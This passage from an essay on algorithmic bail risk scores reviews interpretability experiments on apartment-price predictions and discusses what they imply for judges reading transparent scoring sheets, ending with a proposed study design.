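All the experiments described so far compare a score with no score, or one way of presenting a score with another. To test whether a readable formula helps, researchers have to give everyone the same predictions and show the formula to only some of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with about 3,800 members of the public. Participants used a model to help them estimate New York City apartment prices, a task unrelated to law.

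In the first experiment, some participants saw the model's formula and others saw a black box. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw all eight facts, and everyone saw the same prediction for each apartment used in the main comparisons. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

People who could see that short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people whose model used eight facts and hid its formula. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better by simply accepting the model's figure.

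The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula set the price far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Participants who could see the formula corrected the price less than those given a black box. The result held in a second experiment, in which the researchers cut the prices to levels more typical of the United States.

The likely explanation is that the formula took up people's attention. They were busy with the figures and didn't notice that the apartment was strange. They may also have become attached to their own earlier guess of what the model would predict, which was more accurate, and so higher, if they could see the formula. Two further experiments support this account:

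- When participants estimated each price themselves before seeing the model, those who then saw the formula did no worse at correcting it.
- When a message warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, everyone corrected the price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

A commissioner could note a provisional decision before opening the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) printout. Court staff could also flag facts that make a score misleading, such as a hearing the defendant missed while in hospital, instead of relying on the commissioner to spot them.

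Rudin argues that an interpretable score lets judges adjust for facts it leaves out, but this helps only if they choose the right facts and weigh them correctly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom made better bail decisions than an algorithm did. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was little help in judging the risk.

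The apartment experiments seriously challenge the idea that people use a score more carefully just because they can read its formula. They are much weaker evidence against Rudin's claim that readability exposes errors, because people other than the score's user can also read the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms. They were looking for a weakness and had time to find one. A defence lawyer preparing to challenge a score is in much the same position, while a commissioner with a full list of hearings is closer to the participants.

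Participants had to notice that a correct calculation gave a silly answer. They were not asked to find a wrong entry or judge whether a weight was fair, so the results are weak evidence about cases like Glenn Rodríguez's, where the mistake was a wrong answer on a form.

The legal experiments in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review don't settle this either, because they compare people who received a recommendation with people who didn't. In the Dane County trial, all the commissioners worked with the same public scoring system, so there was no black-box group.

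Researchers could directly test whether seeing the full scoring sheet helps people notice errors. They could give judges or defence lawyers a case file with a planted error, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, and randomly assign them to see either the final score alone or the full sheet. If 30% noticed the error with the score alone and 45% with the sheet, a study with about 160 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Skeem and colleagues recruited 340 judges, which would be enough. The files should also vary the defendant's race, because people might find more errors with the sheet but still correct them more readily for white defendants than for Black ones.
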